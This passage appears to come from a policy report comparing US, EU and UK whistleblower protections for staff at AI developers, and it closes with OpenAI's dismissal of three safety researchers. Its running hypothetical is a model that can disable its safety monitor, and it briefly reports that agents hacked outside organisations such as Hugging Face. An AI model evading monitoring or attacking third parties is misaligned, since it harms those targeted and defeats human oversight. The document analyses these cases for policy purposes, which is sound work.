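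Under the bill, an employee who reports a danger is protected only if she also reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Federal employees don't face this condition. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words, which they describe as unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that nobody knows what response counts as appropriate, that the employee would have to prove two things instead of one, and that the company could use any cosmetic measure as a defence. The double burden is somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

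A worse problem may be that, read literally, the bill protects an employee who reports a danger only if the company has already failed to respond to it. An employee who told her manager about a danger and was fired that afternoon would not be protected, because the company had not yet failed to respond when she spoke. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but deleting the failure-to-respond requirement would be safer. The requirement mainly excludes complaints about dangers that the company has already dealt with, and an employee who knew about the fix could hardly claim a reasonable belief in the danger anyway.

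### The researcher and the monitor under the bill

The bill would protect the researcher who found that a model can disable its monitor much better than existing federal law does. It would cover her whether she worked on safety or on products, and whether she was an employee or a contractor. Her test result points to a specific danger, and if the company decided to release the model without fixing it, she could reasonably call that a failure to respond. She would still have to explain what serious harm might follow.

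| Recipient | Short warning that the model can disable its monitor | Full explanation that reveals the model's design |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A federal regulator or the US Attorney General | Protected | Probably protected, though the company could call the disclosure unlawful |
| A member of Congress | Protected | Probably protected, with the same difficulty |
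| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

The full explanation is a problem because the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, and no law forbids the release in her case. The company could argue that she disclosed its secrets unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection too. She could reply that the company's failure to respond is an "AI violation" under the bill, but the bill doesn't make that failure illegal.

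Wilson and colleagues proposed extending the trade secret immunity to information about significant risks to the public. The bill doesn't include this extension, which would settle the question. A company that relied only on a confidentiality agreement would have a weaker argument, since no contract may alter a whistleblower's rights under the bill.

### Evaluators, state law and other gaps

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think it leaves out some of the people best placed to notice problems. For example, a researcher at an outside evaluation organisation may test a model before its release under an unpaid partnership, without being an employee or contractor of the company that built it. If she reported a danger to a regulator, the bill would protect her against her own employer, even if her employer didn't cause the danger. But it would not stop the AI company from cutting off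 her organisation's access to its models, and fear of this could keep the whole organisation quiet.

They propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would help invited testers, but probably not independent researchers who test public models without an invitation and risk lawsuits, whom Sayidali and colleagues also worry about.

Grassley has seen a narrow definition leave whistleblowers unprotected before. In 2010 he and Senator Patrick Leahy protested that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The department had dismissed many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries the same year, in the Dodd-Frank Act.

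Another gap is that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, and states have written much of the law specific to AI. An employee who reported that her company had ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53 would have no claim under the bill unless she could also point to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws and name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. The phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" may already include state agencies, but an employee would be safer if the bill named them explicitly.

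Some of the other proposed amendments address harm that back pay can't undo. A court could order a company to keep an employee in her job while her case continued. An employee whose employer withdrew its sponsorship of her visa because of a report could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The amendments would also protect people who help a colleague make a report and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

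The bill has no separate fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also suggest making deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger.

Finally, the proposal would protect public disclosure in three circumstances. An employee could go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The researcher could therefore give a journalist her short warning if the board ignored her. As with the Right to Warn letter, someone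 would have to decide whether the board's action had been adequate. The proposal excludes classified information but doesn't mention trade secrets, so only the bill's requirement of a "lawful act" would discourage her from publishing the model's design.

### The case for a narrower law

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets under the bill. It would protect an employee who took a description of an unreleased model to any of Congress's 535 voting members, few of whose offices could store it securely. LawAI suggests that lawmakers could address this concern by protecting only reports made to a designated government office. That limit would be sensible for full technical explanations but too strict for short warnings, which a member of Congress can use without learning how the model works.

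Wilson and colleagues reply that the government already handles trade secrets for the sake of safety. Federal rules on highly hazardous chemicals require employers to give trade secrets to people who investigate accidents, though employers may ask for confidentiality agreements. Wilson and colleagues also cite Theranos, where three whistleblowers helped prove that the blood-testing technology did not work. The supposed secret was part of the wrongdoing, so a law that kept it from regulators would have protected the fraud.

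Employees might also use the law opportunistically. Suppose an engineer hears on 1 March that she may be fired for poor performance, emails her manager about a danger on 10 March, and is fired on 1 April. Under the bill, she would have to show that her email contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would instead presume retaliation whenever a company acted against someone within 90 days of their report, so the company would have to prove otherwise.

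Her employer could answer either claim with performance records made before 10 March, and she would still need a reasonable belief in the danger. The bill also offers no reward like the SEC's, which removes one motive for inventing a report. Still, weak claims cost money to defend, and double back pay would encourage some of them. The 90-day presumption would worsen this problem more than the other amendments would. It also seems less necessary, since the bill already requires the employee to show only that her report contributed to the employer's action against her.

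Another objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a law that covers almost every employer that uses AI. The phrase has long been used in federal employment, which partly answers the objection, but those cases offer limited guidance on whether a test score predicts harm from a new kind of software. Some reports will be wrong. Wilson and colleagues accept this in order to catch real catastrophes, and that tradeoff is reasonable when the report goes to a regulator who can check it in private.

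### The Great American AI Act

Congress may instead take up whistleblowing as part of a larger AI law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. The draft would require frontier AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

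The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn leading state laws against retaliation into national standards. The laws of Illinois and New York protect more people than SB 53 does, so the reach of a national standard would depend on which state's law Congress copied. Sayidali and colleagues say that the federal proposals generally let employees act on a reasonable belief, report inside or outside the company, and avoid compulsory arbitration. They call Grassley's bill the strongest, but criticise all the proposals for doing too little about unpaid testers, threats to equity and contracts that deter whistleblowing.

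The draft's regulatory terms resemble California's. Its defined terms include "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte's later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. If Congress tied whistleblower protection to that definition, the tester with the industrial machinery would have to predict a disaster of that size to qualify, whereas under Grassley's bill a serious danger to a few workers might be enough.

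In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The Great American AI Act could also remove some protection. It contains a clause that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that clause covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, California employees would have to rely on whatever federal terms replaced them. Grassley's bill has no such clause, so a safety researcher in San Francisco could use it alongside SB 53.

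## European and British rules on going public

Unlike Grassley's bill, EU and British laws protect some employees who go to the press. These laws cover many people at frontier AI developers, including staff at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an employee in Dublin would rely on the Irish version. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. For example, a company might defeat the purpose of the rules by completing every required risk assessment and then ignoring the results.

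The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also covers breaches at other organisations that people deal with through their work, so a tester at an outside evaluator could report the AI company whose model she is testing. The ban on retaliation extends to the organisation she works for, which addresses a gap that Gitau and colleagues found in the American bill.

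### When the directive reached the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came five years after the directive. Article 87 of the Act applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements" of the Act. Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date set by Article 113, because it is not in any of the parts of the Act that have their own dates.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several dates in the AI Act, postponing most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that the Omnibus did not change Article 87 or the Act's general application date, so the whistleblower protection began on 2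 August 2026 as planned.

The postponement still limits what some employees can report, because a company can't break a rule that doesn't apply yet. It matters less at frontier AI developers, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Article 87 appears to protect public disclosures as well as reports to the company or an authority. It covers both reporting and "the protection of persons reporting such infringements", and the directive's definition of a "reporting person" includes someone who discloses a breach publicly. A company might argue that public disclosures are excluded because the directive defines "reporting" and "public disclosure" separately, but this argument looks weak.

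National law is a bigger worry because the EU did not add the AI Act to the list of laws in the directive's annex, and a country that copied the list into its own statute may have left the Act out. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains the Act, warns that some member states may be slow to apply the protection and advises people to seek legal help before they report.

### Three routes to the press

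Article 15 of the directive protects public disclosure if the employee meets any one of three conditions:

- She reported the breach to an authority, whether or not she told her company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
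- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

The fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter left open who decides that a process has failed. The first condition partly settles this by setting deadlines. A company has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and three more months to give feedback. An authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An employee whose board has ignored her for a year still doesn't meet this condition until she has also reported to an authority. Somebody may also have to decide whether a last-day reply promising an investigation counts as "appropriate action".

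The second condition has no waiting period and requires no earlier report. The whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the danger was real, but there must still be a breach, so a lawful danger doesn't qualify, however imminent it is.

The directive's examples for the third condition are an authority that colludes in the breach and evidence that someone may hide or destroy. These are only examples, so an employee could also argue that an authority was too understaffed to deal with her report. She would need to tie that to "the particular circumstances of the case", and a general belief that regulators are slow probably wouldn't be enough.

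### Secrets, contracts and proof

An employee who follows these rules has much stronger protection against lawsuits than any of the American laws gives her. Under Article 21 of the directive, she does not violate any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind", provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This covers claims for breach of secrecy, defamation and disclosure of trade secrets, and the American immunity for trade secrets is much narrower.

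A whistleblower isn't liable for obtaining the information unless doing so was a separate crime, so how she got it matters less than it would in California. An engineer who copied a test report she was allowed to open would normally be safe, but one who broke into a colleague's account might not be.

If her employer then dismisses her, she has to show only that she made the disclosure and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds for the dismissal. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

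Article 24 bars any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving or limiting these rights, including a clause that sends future disputes to arbitration. If OpenAI had used its 2024 exit form in Dublin, an employee could have ignored the non-disparagement and concealment clauses to disclose a breach under the directive, but not to publish an essay calling the company's lawful strategy reckless.

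### The AI Office's anonymous inbox

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. People can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

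The general public can use a separate complaints tool. It requires the sender's name and excludes breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. A researcher worried about a frontier model should therefore use the whistleblower tool.

The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and say within fourteen whether it can handle the matter, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The directive treats people who report to EU bodies like those who report to national authorities, so a report to the office should count towards Article 15's first condition.

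For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* noted that some reports were protected anyway because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection or privacy. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool.

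Someone in San Francisco can use it too, but the directive gives her little help if her employer finds out. The enforceable protections apply to employees whose contracts are under EU law, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff of AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). She may instead have a promise from her company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta, have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks from their models. The promise covers risks as well as breaches, but it is unclear whether an employee could sue over it.

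### Danger to one person is enough in Britain

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and has its own older system in the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43B protects a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to "the health or safety of any individual".

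The health and safety ground doesn't require a breach of law, and danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk. However, the worker must disclose "information". Saying that a model disabled its monitor in 30 tests qualifies, while saying only that the company is reckless probably doesn't.

The danger must also have occurred, be occurring or be "likely" to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals apply that reading here, a company could argue that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening isn't likely. The worker could answer that the Act requires only that someone is likely to be *endangered*, not that someone is likely to be hurt. Driving without brakes, for example, endangers others even if the driver usually gets home safely.

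Later sections set out whom she may tell. Telling her employer is the easiest to justify. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator on an official list, if she reasonably believes that the problem falls within its remit and that what she says is substantially true. No regulator on the list appears to have frontier AI as its main subject. The Health and Safety Executive deals with some dangers that work activities pose to the public, but it is not an obvious choice for assessing whether a language model can evade its monitor.

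Section 43G covers wider disclosures, including those to the press. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be speaking "for purposes of personal gain", and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
- No regulator is prescribed for the problem, and she reasonably believes that her employer will probably conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells it.
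- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

When a tribunal decides whether a whistleblower acted reasonably in going public, it considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing and what the employer did about her earlier warning. There is no fixed period she must wait before going public.

Under section 43H, the three conditions do not apply if the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The whistleblower must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and make a reasonable choice of recipient.

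Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as" it purports to stop her making a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement survives, so a confidentiality clause can still bind her if a tribunal later finds that her disclosure wasn't protected. The agreement that Neel Nanda signed with Anthropic contained exceptions for whistleblowing, but a British worker would have the same right without them.

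### The researcher in Dublin

Suppose the researcher from the monitor example works in Dublin, and her company plans to release the model across the EU in eleven days. She first has to identify a breach of EU law. Kodama and Chen explain that companies must generally meet the AI Act's safety requirements if they have trained a model with at least 10^25 computing operations and deployed it in the EU. Signatories of the Code of Practice must assess and manage the risk of losing control of a model. If her company plans to release the model without dealing with the monitor problem, she has a reasonable case that a breach is about to happen. The directive covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so she needn't wait for the release.

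The company could reply that it had assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and lawfully decided to go ahead. It might also point out that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion would matter more if the company meant to use the model only internally, or to release it only in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts disagree over whether the Act covers the summer 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. This disagreement may help the researcher a little, since she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies.

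An employee in Ireland who has no breach to report under the EU Whistleblower Directive could turn to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which also covers dangers to the health or safety of any individual. The directive lets member states give more protection than it requires. An employee in a country without a broader law like Ireland's might have no claim.

She can report to her board or the AI Office immediately. She would probably have to rely on imminent danger to justify going to a journalist before the release. Her case would be strong if the company were about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies. It would be weaker if customers could use the model only through the company's servers, where the company could switch it off.

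She could instead argue that reporting to an authority risked retaliation, but this is harder to argue because the company would ask why she hadn't used the AI Office's anonymous tool. If the contents of her report could identify her, she could reasonably answer that the tool wouldn't have kept her anonymous.

### The researcher in London

In London she needs to connect the monitor to somebody's health or safety, but not to a breach of law. That would be fairly easy if hospitals were going to use the model to adjust drug doses. If the model summarised meetings, her case would be as hard to make as in California.

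If an employee emails the board about a worrying result on Monday and learns on Wednesday that the release will go ahead unchanged, she has met one of section 43G's conditions and can argue that it is now reasonable to tell someone outside the company. A tribunal might disagree if the company had asked her for two more days to check the result.

British law also better protects an employee who confides in an outside evaluator. Sections 43G and 43H don't require public disclosure, so she could tell an evaluator in confidence, and choosing a discreet expert would help show that she acted reasonably. The EU directive protects reports inside the company, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public. Telling an evaluator in confidence is none of these unless the company has hired that evaluator to run its reporting channel. An employee in Dublin might therefore be safer telling a newspaper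 than telling an evaluator.

| Recipient | Dublin, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | London, if she reasonably believes someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Protected | Protected |
| A regulator | Protected, including the AI Office | Protected if the regulator is prescribed for the problem; otherwise as for a journalist |
| An outside evaluator | Not clearly protected | Protected if she meets section 43G or 43H |
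| A journalist, short warning | Protected if she meets an Article 15 condition | Protected if she meets section 43G or 43H |
| A journalist, full explanation | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

Publishing the full explanation isn't protected in either city, for similar reasons. Under the directive, she must reasonably believe that what she discloses is necessary to reveal the breach. If "the model can disable its monitor" is enough to alert the public, describing how it does so is unnecessary, and the company could sue her over that part. A British tribunal would ask whether it was reasonable to publish a method that other people might copy. She could more easily justify giving the details to a regulator, which needs them to check her claim.

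Accepting money for her story could defeat a whistleblower's claim in London. If a newspaper paid her £20,000, the company would argue that she had spoken for personal gain, which would rule out protection under both sections 43G and 43H. She might reply that she had decided to warn people before anyone offered to pay, but she would be wiser to refuse the money. The EU directive has no such condition, so payment alone shouldn't deprive her of its protection in Dublin.

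### Three months and a release next week

Supporters of staged disclosure can fairly say that it protects both sides. The company or the regulator can correct a mistaken alarm in private, and trade secrets stay confidential while they check it. The employee gets a deadline, after which she may go public if nobody has responded. Ganz and Koch argue that without fixed deadlines, people tend to assume nobody will act on a report, and that this assumption is the main deterrent to whistleblowing.

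The deadlines work much better for reports about a company that has hidden a faulty product for years than for reports about a model release. If the Dublin researcher writes to the AI Office on a Monday and the release is on Friday of the following week, the office has until two days before the release to acknowledge her report. It doesn't have to tell her whether the case is within its powers until a week after the release. Feedback could take three months, by which time the company might have released another model.

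The office may also struggle to move faster. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission disclosed in October that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacking incidents. The office may have sent the requests some weeks earlier, but the companies had already made those incidents public.

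The exception for imminent danger addresses much of this criticism, because the researcher doesn't have to wait three months when the danger is days away. But she has to judge the danger alone. If a court later decides that it wasn't imminent and she met neither of the other conditions, she loses both the protection for her job and the immunity from the company's claims. A cautious person will probably wait while the model is released.

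A faster first answer would reduce that risk while keeping the stages. The AI Office could promise to tell anyone who reports a problem with a scheduled release, within two working days, whether it will examine the problem before the release date. If the office refused or didn't reply, that person would be free to give the public a short warning. The office would only have to decide in that time whether to start an investigation, which even a small unit could probably manage if few such reports arrive.

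Britain's more flexible test already allows an employee to go public within days, but she has to guess what a tribunal will consider reasonable. If her concern is a release next week, that seems better than waiting for the EU's three-month deadline. If the problem will still exist after that deadline, the EU's rules give her a clearer idea of when she can safely speak.

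## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three broke its policies on sensitive information. Of the laws described so far, only Britain's gives much protection to an employee who confides in an outside evaluator.

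Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Staff can search these notes for signs that the model is planning something harmful, but only if the notes remain legible. In a 2025 paper the two led before joining OpenAI, they and their coauthors asked developers to preserve this ability. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

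### From a news leak to three dismissals

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate and assigned Korbak to the team working with METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

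Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about a separate matter, a proposal Greenblatt had drafted that summer asking companies not to build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

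On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company told staff that it was investigating a leak. In late September its security team questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

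A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Greenblatt has denied giving The Information any confidential information.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they posted on X on 8 October. They denied being the source of The Information's article. They asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

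OpenAI had already told its staff on 7 October that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to a memo it shared with NPR (report carried by KJZZ). On 9 October it wrote on X that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

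### What the two sides agree on

OpenAI has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from the people it dismissed.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
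| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had authorisation and shared no secrets | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her old access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

Both sides accept that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR and that Wang could open the executive's email. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. Korbak defends using it but does not claim that the company had approved it.

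OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it gave no examples. According to the post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to an outsider and never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

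OpenAI's comment about Wang is puzzling because its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. If the company had no problem with her access to the email, it presumably objected to something she did afterwards, but it has not said what. In their letter, the researchers also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised this with them and that the rumours are based on a mistaken assumption.

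The public therefore doesn't know which policies OpenAI applied, what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it or who leaked to The Information.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI replied, its answer does not appear to be public.

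The lawmakers described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" who were dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. The lawmakers meant this as support, but it conflicts with the researchers' own account that they shared nothing confidential and were only doing their jobs.

No lawsuit by any of the three appears to have become public by late November. California has sued over the Hugging Face attack, but the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and a ruling under either would not settle whether OpenAI dismissed these employees lawfully.

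### Whom, what and how

Korbak's claim that talking to METR was his job and OpenAI's claim that he broke its policies could both be true. An employee may be allowed to work with an evaluator but not to share a particular fact with it or to use a particular channel.

Suppose a company assigns the researcher from the monitor example to help METR study an incident. That assignment doesn't necessarily allow her to tell METR how the next model disables its monitor. Even if the company lets her share that, she could break a rule by sending it through Signal instead of the company's Slack. She might break the same rule without revealing anything confidential if she used Signal just to say she was running ten minutes late.

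Korbak had permission to work with METR, but his remark that this was his job doesn't show which facts he could share or whether he could use Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that doesn't show whether anyone had told him so. Many workplaces never formally approve the apps their employees use every day. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. If so, he may have broken a rule that the company wrote, or began to enforce, only after he sent the messages.

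Balesni's case depends more on the wording of his authorisation. If OpenAI let him discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, he could presumably explain its argument. It is less clear that he could send the text, even if it contained no secrets, or answer questions about the designs that had prompted it. This was harder to judge because Greenblatt was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI while also campaigning for limits on model design. Permission to discuss the attack with him didn't automatically cover new designs, and both subjects could easily come up in the same chat.

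A company has good reasons to control which apps its staff use for work messages. It can keep and search Slack messages, but it can't recover Signal messages that have been automatically deleted. Companies that expect a lawsuit must usually preserve relevant messages, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected one over the Hugging Face attack, though it doesn't appear to have given this as a reason. Disappearing messages also protect confidential information if someone steals the phone, which supports Korbak's defence.

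The deleted messages also make it harder to find out what happened, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. Using the setting is itself only weak evidence of a leak, because Korbak is probably right that many careful people in Silicon Valley use it.

### The terms Anthropic gave METR

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic published rules that would have answered some of these questions for its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

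METR's six-person team has Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

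OpenAI's terms for outside researchers have been tighter. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard NDA, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers first got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

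On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. The new agreements fall well short of that, as the blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which also welcomed the choice of partners. Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms on talking to employees.

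| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and records |
| What may the company withhold? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, or whose release would threaten security or intellectual property |
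| Which employees may talk? | Anthropic told staff to share information outside the excluded categories | OpenAI approves a list; if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| What may the evaluator publish? | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it may publicly question | Its findings, subject to redactions that OpenAI may not request merely because a finding is unfavourable |

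Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an employee contradicts her managers and Apollo can't verify her account independently, it may need those same managers' permission to publish it.

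The difference would matter in the monitor case. At Anthropic, the researcher could apparently tell METR that a model can disable its monitor, but she would have to leave out any details that revealed the model's architecture. At OpenAI, she could talk to anyone she chose at Apollo only if she was on the approved list. Otherwise Apollo would have to involve OpenAI, so she couldn't consult Apollo confidentially.

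Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

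Anthropic's terms have serious limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the kinds of evidence removed, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, even though they can't check it.

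Excluding architectures would also have been awkward for someone like Balesni, whose main worry was that a new architecture could make models impossible to monitor. Under Anthropic's rule, he would have known that he could not give METR the details of such a design, so he could not have gotten its opinion on what worried him most. But he would have been much less likely to lose his job over a misunderstanding.

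### Is an evaluator a protected recipient?

US law mostly does not protect employees who report to an evaluator. Neither California's whistleblower laws nor the federal trade secret immunity covers these reports, and Grassley's bill wouldn't either. An employee at a Californian company therefore needs the company's permission to talk to METR. The company wrote the terms of that permission, may have changed them since, and will be the first to decide whether she exceeded them.

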